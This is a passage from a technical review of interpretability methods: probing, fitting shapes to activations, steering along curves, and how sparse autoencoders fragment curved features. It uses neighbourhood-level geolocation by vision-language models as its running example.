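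A researcher could collect several hundred photographs from each of 20 neighbourhoods in one city and keep the ones that the model places correctly with search and written reasoning off. The researcher would then fit two kinds of probe at every layer. The first predicts coordinates and is tested on neighbourhoods left out of its training. The second gives each neighbourhood a direction by averaging, as in the Manhattan study, and tries to identify the neighbourhood of new photographs. The new photographs should come from different streets and photographers than the training set, because otherwise the probe could succeed by recognising a shopfront or a camera.

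If the neighbourhood directions work on new photographs but the coordinate probe doesn't, each answer has its own direction and the test has found no general direction for position. If both fail on photographs that the model places correctly, the position may be in another token or in a form that these probes can't detect, as with the remainders in the 3-5-7 code.

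## Testing for curved and multi-dimensional encodings

A coordinate probe looks for one direction per coordinate and a neighbourhood probe looks for one per place, so neither shows how a network arranges places if its activations follow a curve or a surface as position changes. Researchers have a fairly standard way to look for such shapes, but have mostly applied it to simple concepts such as days, dates and counts.

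### From averages to a fitted shape

The researcher collects many inputs for each value of one concept and varies everything else about them as much as possible. For days of the week, the inputs are many different questions whose answer is Monday, many whose answer is Tuesday, and so on. Averaging the activation vectors for each answer cancels most of the other differences between the questions and leaves seven points, one for each day. The researcher then fits a shape, such as a line or a circle, to these points.

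A flexible curve can pass through almost any seven points, so a good fit alone is weak evidence that the model uses the curve. A stronger test is to replace the model's activation vector with points along the curve. If the model uses the curve, its answer should change in the order the curve predicts, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) carried out the whole procedure on Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each answer, reduced them to 64 dimensions and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They also fitted a second curve to the model's answers, treating each answer as a list of probabilities for the possible days. The second curve showed how the model's answers normally vary, so they could compare its answers under steering with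 that pattern.

### Features that need more than one direction

Some shapes are just several separate directions viewed together. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a definition that rules these out. Under this definition, a feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts a and b that either are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or form a mixture in which they never occur together, such as separate directions for different breeds of dog. All other features are irreducible.

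Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts. On an idealized map, knowing a place's latitude doesn't help predict its longitude, so the map is two one-dimensional features. In real photographs the two are not independent, because almost every photograph taken at 50° south comes from Patagonia. Whether a feature counts as irreducible therefore depends on the inputs as well as the network.

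Suppose a network places the days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at an angle of zero. Two directions give each day's coordinates.

| Day | First direction (cosine) | Second direction (sine) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

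The cosine has the same value for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. The sine has a different value for every day, but Tuesday and Wednesday are only 0.19 apart. Along any other single direction in the plane, the closest two days are no further apart than this, while neighbouring days on the circle are 0.87 apart. If each direction carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a tester reading only the sine would mistake Wednesday for Tuesday about 17 percent of the time. A tester reading both directions would make this mistake less than once in 100,000 readings.

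Real activations never fit the definition perfectly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to being reducible. Their separability index is the smallest mutual information between the feature's two parts across all rotations, and it is zero if some rotation makes the parts independent. For an ideal circle of seven equally common days, it is 1.95 of the 2.81 bits needed to identify a day. Their mixture index is the largest share of inputs that fall within a narrow band around a straight line. A line crosses a circle at most twice, so the index for the ideal circle is two days in seven, or 29 percent.

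Engels and colleagues found that two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. They then intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that these models use such circles to work out which day or month comes a given number of steps after another.

However, a model may not use the most obvious shape for its calculation. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes four months after June. Earlier work had found that the model treats this as the addition 6 + 4 and represents the numbers on several rings, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The ring with period 5 puts 3, 8 and 13 at the same point, so a number's position on it gives the remainder after division by 5, much like a block in the 3-5-7 code. A tester who found a circle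 of twelve months could easily miss the rings used for the addition.

### How a model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a curved code. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed width. The model has to count the characters already on the line, compare the count with the width of earlier lines and determine whether the next word fits. It receives tokens instead of characters, so it has to learn how long each token is. The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model put the breaks in the right places with high probability.

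When the researchers averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six directions accounted for 95 percent of their variance. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a tester who ran only the probe could have reported a counting direction and missed the curve.

The twists are not evidence of a special counting mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues show that they appear whenever a network has to fit many values into a few dimensions while keeping neighbours similar and distant values distinct. The interventions are better evidence. Removing the counting subspace from one early layer had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The researchers then took a line of 42 characters whose next word was "aluminum" and replaced the count in the activation vector a:

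a_new = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ₄₂ and μ_c are the average activations for 42 characters and for some other count, c. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. They made this edit in three neighbouring layers and at the last two tokens, keeping the two counts consistent with each other. An edit to one token in one layer might have left the old count available elsewhere.

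One advantage of the curve over a single direction is that it can keep character counts apart without making any vector very long. With equal steps along a single direction, the vector for 150 characters would have to be 150 times as long as the vector for one. Transformers rescale activation vectors to a standard size, which makes such a large range hard to use.

Values encoded on curves are also easy to compare. An attention head, which passes information between tokens, multiplies two sets of numbers to score how much to take from each token. If the count i and the line width k each had a single direction, the score would be proportional to i × k, which has no peak where the two match. If both lie on circles, the head can rotate one of them, giving a score like cos(θᵢ − θₖ + φ), which peaks when the two angles differ by a fixed amount. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the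 counting curve this way and respond when the count is slightly below the line width.

A small subspace holds the count, but the model needs many components to build and read it. The output of each important head in the first layer is almost a straight line, and only the sum of several heads' outputs is a curve. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across two layers reach 0.97. Later, several heads compare the count with the line width. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, and the others distinguish the two cases. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word occupy almost perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. Depending on the layer, a tester could therefore find a curve, a group of heads that jointly compute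 the result, or a nearly linear code for the same skill.

The researchers made little progress with their first probes because they were probing for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. People who study geolocation could make the same mistake by probing for longitude, which is a convenient coordinate for maps but may not be for a network.

Todd and colleagues found a similar curve in the open-weights model Llama-3.1-8B. In layer 5, three directions accounted for 96.8 percent of the variance of the averages, and the curve resembled a helix. Removing those three directions sharply increased the model's errors, while removing three random ones had little or no effect. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared several open models and found that size alone did not determine how well they broke lines.

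But copying a better curve into the model barely improved its performance. Llama's line breaks missed the right position by 13.5 characters on average. Todd and colleagues fine-tuned one copy to predict line breaks better, which cut the error to 4.6 characters. They trained another only to make its internal helix more regular, which cut the error to 7.3. When they copied the helix from either version into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. On the months task, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 36.3 to over 70 percent, but copying the improved rings into the original model raised it only to 37.3 percent. Both kinds of training evidently changed something besides the target shape. A curve can therefore be necessary for a skill without containing everything that determines how well the model performs it.

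### Comparing candidate shapes

Researchers often choose a shape by looking at a plot, which makes it easy to see the one they expected. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a way to compare several shapes on the same activations. Each hypothesis specifies the distance dᵢⱼ that should separate any two values. For dates, a straight line puts late December far from early January, while a circle puts them next to each other. The method then finds the linear projection W whose distances match the hypothesis best, and scores it on examples that it did not use for fitting:

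S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ².

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are activation vectors, and the sums run over all pairs. The score S, known as stress, is zero for a perfect fit.

In the models the researchers tested, dates fitted a circle best, and lengths of time fitted a line with logarithmic spacing. The best shape also depended on the question. When the researchers asked who was born in spring instead of who did something first, the same dates formed clusters. A tester should therefore fit the shape while the model is doing the task of interest, as with probes.

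The scores for different shapes were often close, so the researchers had to resample repeatedly to choose the best one. They also shuffled the labels as a control. For one task in Llama-3.2-3B, this raised the stress from about 0.11 to 0.63, so the good fit depended on the real labels. Adding noise to as few as two of the fitted dimensions reduced the model's accuracy, whereas noise in a random subspace of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model uses the subspace, but not that it uses the fitted shape, because noise disrupts a line and a circle alike.

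Tiblias and colleagues also tested the names of cities around the world, and a sphere fitted best in all three models, though by a small margin. In Llama-3.2-3B, the sphere's typical error was about 32 percent of the typical distance between cities, compared with 35 percent for the next-best shape. For cities spread evenly over the globe, 32 percent would be nearly 3,000 km. A tester would learn nothing from the same comparison within a single city, because over 20 km the Earth's surface departs from a flat plane by only about 8 metres. The researchers report no intervention on the sphere.

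### Moving along the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances along the curve of activations with distances along the curve of answers, then repeated the comparison using straight-line distances between the activations. The table gives the correlations.

| Task | Distance along the curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
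| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The activations came from layer 28 of 32, where the model has nearly finished computing its answer, so some agreement between the two curves is expected. Agreement in the middle of the network would be more surprising.

The researchers then replaced the activations with 50 points along each path. The most likely answer moved smoothly through neighbouring values along the curve, but on the straight line probability jumped between values that were not neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day or month. They scored each path by how far the model's answers strayed from its natural ones. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering (2026)* describes the same measure and proposes learning the curve from unlabelled data, which could help a tester who doesn't know what values the concept takes.

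Straight-line steering can work between close values even when the code is curved, so a tester who tries only short moves may not be able to tell a curve from a line. On the circle of days, the activation halfway along a straight line from Monday to Tuesday is still 90 percent of the normal distance from the centre. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, it is only 22 percent, and near the centre the seven days are hard to tell apart. In simulations with adjustable curvature, *Curveball Steering (2026)* found that straight-line steering broke down as the curvature increased, while a curved alternative stayed stable.

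In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) used a task that requires a model to represent both the mean and the standard deviation of a distribution. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a long list of numbers sampled from a bell-shaped distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched that distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve. Varying the standard deviation with the mean fixed produced another curve.

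They then tried to move the model's mean from 300 to 500 by steering towards the activations for 700. Steering along a straight line moved the mean to 500 but made the spread much too large. For comparison, an even mixture of the distributions centred on 300 and 700 also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is 224. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100. A tester who checked only the mean would have judged both methods successful.

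A working model can also produce a wide spread. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. So the model sometimes leaves the curve without any intervention. The experiment shows that the curve is the right path for changing the mean alone, but not that the model always stays on it.

The example closest to geographic position comes from a simulated car in a valley. In Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, researchers trained a small model on images of the car to predict the next image from the current state and a push to the left or right. The activations for the car's positions formed a string, with nearby positions next to each other. Moving along the string made the car in the predicted image travel smoothly over the hills. Moving in a straight line between the activations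 for two positions garbled the image, and sometimes the car jumped to an unrelated place because the line crossed another part of the string.

This is good evidence that a network can encode position as a curve even though position is a single number. But every image showed the same valley, with the car's position plainly visible. A vision-language model has to infer a street's location from indirect clues, and street locations vary in two dimensions.

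### Codes that no small subspace contains

All of these curves lie inside small linear subspaces. A tester can find such a subspace with linear methods, remove it by setting a few weighted sums to zero, or swap its contents between inputs. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in one sense, because they occupy a linear subspace, and non-linear in another, because they need more than one direction. These findings are evidence against the idea that every concept has a single direction, but activations could still be sums of separate parts, some of which have several dimensions.

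A code can also contradict that second idea. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to memorize and repeat sequences of tokens. The smallest networks recorded each token's position by the size of its contribution instead of by its direction. The researchers compare this code to an onion because it has layers and any direction cuts across several of them.

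As a toy example, a network could store the digits 4, 7 and 2 in one number by adding 4, 0.7 and 0.02 to get 4.72. If every digit is equally likely, a linear probe on this number has an R² of 0.99 for the first digit, 0.01 for the second and 0.0001 for the third. A decoder can recover all three by reading the first digit, subtracting it, multiplying the remainder by ten and repeating. The second digit has no subspace of its own, so removing the direction erases all three digits. A very precise longitude has the same structure, and its last few digits identify the neighbourhood.

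Only networks with 48 or 64 hidden units relied solely on the onion code. Those with 128 or more learned a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence, although Csordás and colleagues note that these subspaces could coexist with the onion mechanism. Later work on large language models has focused mainly on curves inside subspaces, and none of the language models described in this section uses an onion code. Large transformers may not face the shortage of space that the small recurrent networks did. The result still matters for testing because the usual interventions swap linear subspaces and would fail on an onion code. It also encouraged researchers to consider more flexible decoders, which have a problem of their own.

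### Whether directions could explain the curves

Vompa (2026) argues in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* that a curve of possible values is distinct from the features active on a given input. The days of the week may form a circle, but Monday is a single point that a linear boundary can separate from the rest. In the table of days, the value along the cosine direction is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from every other day.

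Sarfati and colleagues found the same thing in a real model. Their linear probes identified the mean of a list of numbers, from nine possible values, with 87 to 99 percent accuracy, depending on the layer. So a tester who looks for one direction per value can succeed even when the values lie along a curve. The probes also formed an ordered family, since the researchers could estimate the probe for a mean of 350 from its neighbours at 300 and 400. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked less well on pairs further along the curve. Probes for unrelated categories such as cats and horses would not show this order.

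Separable values can also be too close together to tell apart reliably. On a circle of 150 values, a direction aimed at one value gives a projection of 1 for that value and 0.999 for the next, so even slight noise would hide the difference. Extra dimensions help by letting the curve bend more, but in Gurnee and colleagues' study, probes with one direction per count were still typically off by five characters. If neighbourhoods lay on a smooth surface, probes with one direction per neighbourhood could similarly confuse adjacent ones.

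Vompa's mathematics does make it more plausible that every place has its own direction. If directions are chosen randomly and there is no other noise, about 9,600 dimensions can hold 149 million features with 50 active at once. There is then a 99 percent probability that every reading differs from its true value by no more than half of full strength. He calls the link between these results and how language models work speculative.

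Another objection is that simpler features may produce the curve. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose that networks build activations from a fixed set of basic features, each with its own direction. Curves can then appear just because some features tend to be active together. For example, a network might have four perpendicular directions, one for each season. If each season's feature fades as the next one grows, so that early March activates winter and spring equally, the average activations trace a closed loop over the year. Yet the network has only four separate directions, and the spring direction is no closer to winter's than to fall's.

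Peng and colleagues show that small sets of features can reproduce curves for dates and colours. They studied embedding models, which turn a text into one vector and don't generate an answer, so their evidence can't show whether features or curves predict behaviour better. Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as complementary. In their study, ten features were enough to rebuild the counting curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature, but such features also split a single curve into pieces that look unrelated.

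The two accounts make different predictions about combinations of dates. If winter and summer are separate features, a network should be able to represent both at full strength, for example in a text that compares them. If dates exist only as points on a circle, winter and summer cancel out and leave the activation near the centre. A tester can add both to the activation and see whether the model treats the result as two dates or becomes incoherent.

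### Decoders that can find anything

A more powerful decoder could find curved and onion encodings that a linear probe misses, but a decoder with no limits will succeed on almost anything. A lookup table could assign the right neighbourhood to each of 10,000 activation vectors, and it would work just as well on the raw pixels or on the activations of a network with random weights. Testing on new photographs rules out the lookup table, but a large enough decoder could learn to geolocate photographs by itself. Its success would then show only that the activations contain clues to the location, as the photographs do.

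The problem remains when researchers use interventions. Under causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if, for some map between the two, swapping values inside the network has the same effects as swapping the values of the algorithm's variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an arbitrarily powerful map can match any neural network to any algorithm. With such a map, a researcher could show that a model computes longitude first, or that it never does. The proof concerns unrestricted maps, so it does not undermine findings that rest on a linear subspace and a simple shape, but it does mean that those findings depend on an assumption about how the network encodes information.

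Ideally, the tester sets the limits before seeing the results. The decoder can be a linear projection to a few dimensions followed by a shape with very few adjustable parameters, such as a circle or a helix. The tester should then check that it can predict something it was not fitted to. Todd and colleagues fitted their probes on plain addition and found the same rings when the model worked with months, so the probes could not have learned anything about months. Another good check is to leave out whole values. A curve fitted without any Wednesdays should still pass close to Wednesday, and steering to that point should make the model answer "Wednesday".

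The controls for linear probes apply here too. If the decoder does nearly as well with shuffled labels, on an untrained network or in a random subspace of the same size, its score reflects its own capacity rather than the encoding being tested. Sutter and colleagues warn that once researchers allow nonlinear maps, they have no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. A tester who needs a larger decoder should therefore report how the score changes with decoder size. A score that rises only when the decoder is large enough to solve the task by itself provides little evidence about the network.

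### Position within a city

No published study has shown a curved or multi-dimensional encoding of position at the scale of a neighbourhood. Tiblias and colleagues found a sphere that covers the whole world, which they fitted to city names. Beckmann and colleagues' Manhattan network works at street level, but their edits jumped from one intersection to another and did not test whether the positions in between lie on a continuous surface.

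Tokyo would be a good test case because the Yamanote railway line loops through many of its best-known districts. On the line's western side, Shinjuku lies between Shibuya and Ikebukuro. A tester could collect street photographs taken near each station, keep those that the model places correctly unaided, and average the activations for each district. The tester should then fit a flat map, a ring and a set of unrelated clusters to these averages, leaving out several districts, and steer from Shibuya to Ikebukuro along each shape.

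If the model uses a continuous code for position, its answer should pass through Shinjuku on the way from Shibuya to Ikebukuro, even if the tester left Shinjuku out of the fit. If each district has an unrelated direction, the answer should switch straight from Shibuya to Ikebukuro. A ring would need a further check, because the model has surely read ordered lists of the stations and could have learned the loop from them. Testing districts away from the railway would settle this, because a map of the city has to place them correctly and a list of stations does not mention them.

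## Reading sparse autoencoder features when the encoding is curved

Fitting a curve to averages works only for concepts the tester has already thought of, because it needs examples of every value. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from unlabelled activation vectors, so it can find concepts nobody was looking for. But because each latent has a single direction, an SAE can reproduce a curve accurately and still split it among latents that look unrelated.

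### The training objective and the usual search

An SAE computes a strength for each latent and then adds up the latents' directions in those proportions. *SAGE* (2025), a method for describing latents in words, uses the standard form:

f = ReLU(E(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = Df + b₃

Here x is the activation vector, f is the list of strengths and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of D is one latent's direction. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a latent's strength is never negative. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets b to minimize

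‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the strengths. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalizes total strength, which pushes most latents to zero. Some designs use a fixed rule instead of this penalty. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest latents on each input, and a JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero whenever it falls below a learned threshold. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses public SAEs of both kinds, in which a few hundred latents are active at once out of tens of thousands.

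Researchers usually have a language model read the inputs that most strongly activate each latent and write a short label for it. Someone looking for a concept searches the labels, inspects the top few matches and steers the model with one of them. This works well if a single latent carries the concept.

### Twenty-three labels for one curve

Goodfire gives an example from a language model where this search would fail. The model's activations for certain words form a curve ordered by how well the words rhyme with "-ore". The curve runs from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire". Goodfire lists the 23 latents that reconstruct the curve, with their automatic labels.

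| What the label describes | Latents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Words or fragments containing "or" | 17 | Words beginning with "Hor", the prefix "morph", the word "correlation" |
| A fragment containing "ar" | 1 | Names beginning with "Marg" |
| Apparently unrelated topics | 5 | Human evolution, the sides of triangles, gaps between HTML tags |

About half of the labels describe how words begin, and none refers to rhyme or to the ends of words, so a tester who searched them for "rhyme" would find nothing. A tester who steered with the "Hor" latent might get more words like "Horde" but no better rhymes. The 17 labels suggest a pattern when read side by side, but only to someone who already knows that these latents belong together. Goodfire reports no intervention on this curve, so it is unclear whether the model uses it to choose rhymes.

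### Three ways to cover a curve

The training objective can lead to this splitting. In the circle of days described earlier, four latents could point along the positive and negative cosine and sine directions. Tuesday would then be 0.62 of one latent plus 0.78 of another, for a total strength of 1.40, and the average over the seven days would be 1.27. Seven latents, one pointing at each day, reproduce the circle just as exactly with a total strength of 1 for every day. This lowers the sparsity penalty, so an SAE with enough latents will tend to learn separate days instead of the circle.

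Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the curve and is active for every input on it. In shattering, each latent covers its own piece of the curve and is inactive elsewhere. In dilution, many redundant latents cover overlapping stretches, several are active at each point, and no small group covers the whole curve. They call the last two tiling.

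More precisely, an SAE captures a curve to within ε if there is a fixed set S of at most k latents such that

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε

at every point x on the curve. The sum runs over the latents in S, dᵢ is the direction of latent i, and k is the number of dimensions the curve occupies. Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows if four conditions hold:

- The curve lies in a flat k-dimensional subspace.
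- Some k latents in the dictionary span exactly that subspace.
- No two directions in the dictionary overlap by more than μ, where μ < 1/(2k − 1).
- The SAE reconstructs every point on the curve to within ε.

An idealized encoder then captures the curve to within a constant multiple of ε.

These conditions are hard to meet. The second assumes that training has found the right directions, so the theorem is mainly about whether an encoder would use them. For the character-counting curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which occupies about six dimensions, the third condition limits every overlap to 1/11, or about 0.09. Among 32,768 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional activation vector, the closest pair would overlap by about that much. Tiling violates the condition, since neighbouring directions overlap by 0.97 when 24 latents are spread evenly around a circle. The idealized encoder can also give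 latents negative strengths. A real SAE can't, so it needs at least three latents for a circle centred on zero, even though the circle has only two dimensions.

Bhalla and colleagues then tested SAEs on artificial data. They built 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, doughnuts and helices, and placed each at a random orientation in a 128-dimensional space. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing 3 to 25 to be active at once. To score how well an SAE captured a shape, they reconstructed the shape using only about as many latents as it has dimensions and measured the R².

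The autoencoder captured the shapes best with about four active latents. When fewer were active, unrelated shapes shared latents and each shape was broken up. When many more were active, redundant latents fired at every point. Nobody knows how many concepts are active at once in a real network, so a tester can't choose the number of active latents in advance. The test was fairly easy, because the 48 shapes together occupy only about 126 dimensions, so they hardly need to overlap.

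They found dilution in a real language model. They trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and focused on the SAEs that explained at least about 85 percent of the variance. The nine test concepts included colours, temperatures, years and days. On average, adding latents kept improving the reconstruction of a curve well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupies.

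Single latents still had understandable roles. Some followed the last digit of the year, firing once every ten years, and others indicated the decade, so reading the year takes both kinds. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes one latent labelled for cold weather at one end of the temperature curve and another labelled for extreme heat at the other. A tester who found only the cold-weather latent could easily mistake it for a yes-or-no feature.

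Different SAEs also split the same curve differently. Bhalla and colleagues found that the latents' directions matched poorly from one SAE to another, but the positions that the SAEs gave to points on a curve agreed closely. A latent that disappears when a tester retrains the SAE may therefore still have captured part of a real curve.

One of the nine concepts was geographic. The prompts gave a latitude and longitude and asked for the country, and the activations formed a branching tree instead of a flat map. The question may have caused this, since grouping coordinates by country would help a model name the country.

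### Why a larger dictionary may not find rarer features

A tester who finds no latent for a neighbourhood might try an SAE with more latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain why this could fail. They treat training as a decision about how many latents to give each feature. If feature i is active on a share pᵢ of inputs and has loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it receives nᵢ latents, training minimizes

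Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), with Σ nᵢ = N,

where N is the total number of latents.

Suppose omitting a feature adds 1 to the loss on each token where it is active. If a common curve is active on one token in 100, and one more latent would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.001, that latent would reduce the average loss by 0.00001 per token. A latent that reconstructs Shibuya perfectly, but is useful on only one token in a million, would reduce it by 0.000001. In training, the extra latent would therefore go to the curve, splitting it into finer pieces.

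Michaud and colleagues assume that feature frequencies fall as i^−(1+α), where i is the feature's rank, and that the loss on a curve falls as n^−β. If α is less than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is less than α, it grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features found only fivefold. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features because so many latents were used on a single very common curve.

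It is still unknown whether real SAEs behave this way. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre, the loss kept falling slowly as they added latents. When they let that distance vary, as it would if a concept could be strong or weak, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. They consider the varying distance more realistic, and this result is their best evidence against the problem.

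They also looked for tightly packed latents in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models. In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents pointed almost the same way as their nearest neighbour, and in the one they examined closely, those neighbours never fired. Their estimate that α is between 0.5 and 0.7 is doubtful. They infer it from firing frequencies that fall with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, but by their own formula the slope should be −(1 + α), which would make α negative and favour the harmless case.

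SAEs can miss rare features even when the encoding is not curved. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, one popular design explained 67 percent of the variance but recovered only three features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. When frequencies varied, the TopK SAE recovered 43 percent and the other SAEs 7 to 9 percent, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. So a missing latent is weak evidence that the network has no feature for a rare place.

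Extra latents also can't correct an unsuitable encoder. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, show that a latent in a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE responds to everything on one side of a flat boundary, so it can't single out a concept that other concepts surround, or one that differs from them only in magnitude, as in the onion code. They propose SpaDE, an SAE that measures distances to learned example points. It separated such concepts better in their tests, but it explained only about 62 percent of the variance when Bhalla and colleagues tried it on Llama.

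### Grouping latents by how they fire

If an SAE has split a curve, a tester can try to put the pieces back together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They record each latent as sᵢ = 1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, and fit

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to fire together and negative if they avoid each other, after allowing for all the others. Two latents that fire together only because a third usually accompanies both would have a J near zero, although their ordinary correlation is high.

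A clustering algorithm then groups latents with large positive or negative values of J, and the researchers check whether each group's activity occupies only a few dimensions. Mostly positive values within a group indicate capture, and mostly negative values indicate shattering. Dilution produces a mixture of both, which is the hardest pattern to cluster and the one they found in Llama.

They compared five ways of measuring whether latents belong together, in a small test with nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising values gave some of the clearest groups, and so did a much simpler measure, how often one latent fires when another does. Measuring the similarity of the latents' directions did not work. This makes sense because two latents that span a circle can be perpendicular, and so can latents that cover distant parts of it.

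On one of the Llama SAEs, the full procedure recovered temperature, colours and political bias without being given those concepts. It also found a curve that nobody had looked for, tracking the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because latents with mixed roles make the groups less distinct.

How often latents fire together would be especially hard to use as a test for neighbourhoods. If two latents each fire on one token in 100,000, they should fire together by chance about once in 10 billion tokens. The expected number in 500 million tokens is 0.05, so never seeing them together doesn't show that they fire together less often than chance would predict. A tester could get round this by recording latents on thousands of photographs from one city, where the latents for its districts should fire often.

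### Dictionaries made of blocks

Another repair is to change the dictionary so that its basic unit can hold a curve. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group directions into blocks and limit how many blocks can be active, without limiting the directions within an active block. The objective becomes

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks).

No efficient method solves this exactly, so the paper introduces three approximations. The simplest keeps the k blocks with the largest overall strength. All three allow negative strengths, so two directions are enough to represent a circle. A block's overall strength indicates whether a concept is present, and the strengths of its individual directions give the concept's position on the curve.

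They tested these dictionaries on sums of known shapes, where the highest score achievable in practice was 0.99. They also modified two earlier methods with multi-dimensional units, SMixAE and MFA, to follow the same principle.

| Method | R² for recovering each shape | After modification |
|---|---|---|
| Three block dictionaries | 0.93–0.97 | – |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK SAE | 0.53 | – |
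| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

Fel and colleagues generated the data from the same assumption that motivates block dictionaries, so the data suited them. On real activations, where nobody knows the true shapes, they compared how many bits it takes to describe an activation vector with each dictionary. Blocks save bits mainly because there are fewer units to list. Listing which 24 of 32,768 latents are active takes about 281 bits, while listing 8 of about 10,900 three-direction blocks takes about 92. For the vision model DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, and blocks with room for 16 directions still used only two to four on average. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty on unnecessary dimensions within a block.

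The clearest example is in InceptionV1, where single neurons respond to curved lines at particular angles. SAE latents cover angles that fall between those neurons, but each latent still responds to only some angles. One block covered all of them. Fel and colleagues found that it contains components that repeat every 360, 180 and 120 degrees, which explains why some of the original neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve upside down.

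A map of a city might fit into one block, since it needs only a few dimensions. A combination code like the 3-5-7 example would probably be split into three blocks. None of them would identify a place on its own, and the tester would still have to discover that they belong together. Fel, Kowal and Byun expect that other kinds of model will need different dictionaries, as they write in their plain-language account, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*.

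### What the SAE leaves out

An SAE's reconstruction error is the difference between an activation vector and its reconstruction. Searching the latents can't reveal a skill that depends on this error. An SAE that explains 85 percent of the variance leaves out 15 percent, and the information that identifies a neighbourhood could account for far less than that. If one direction encoded latitude for photographs around the world, with a standard deviation of 2,800 km, differences within a city 20 km across would make up about four millionths of that direction's variance.

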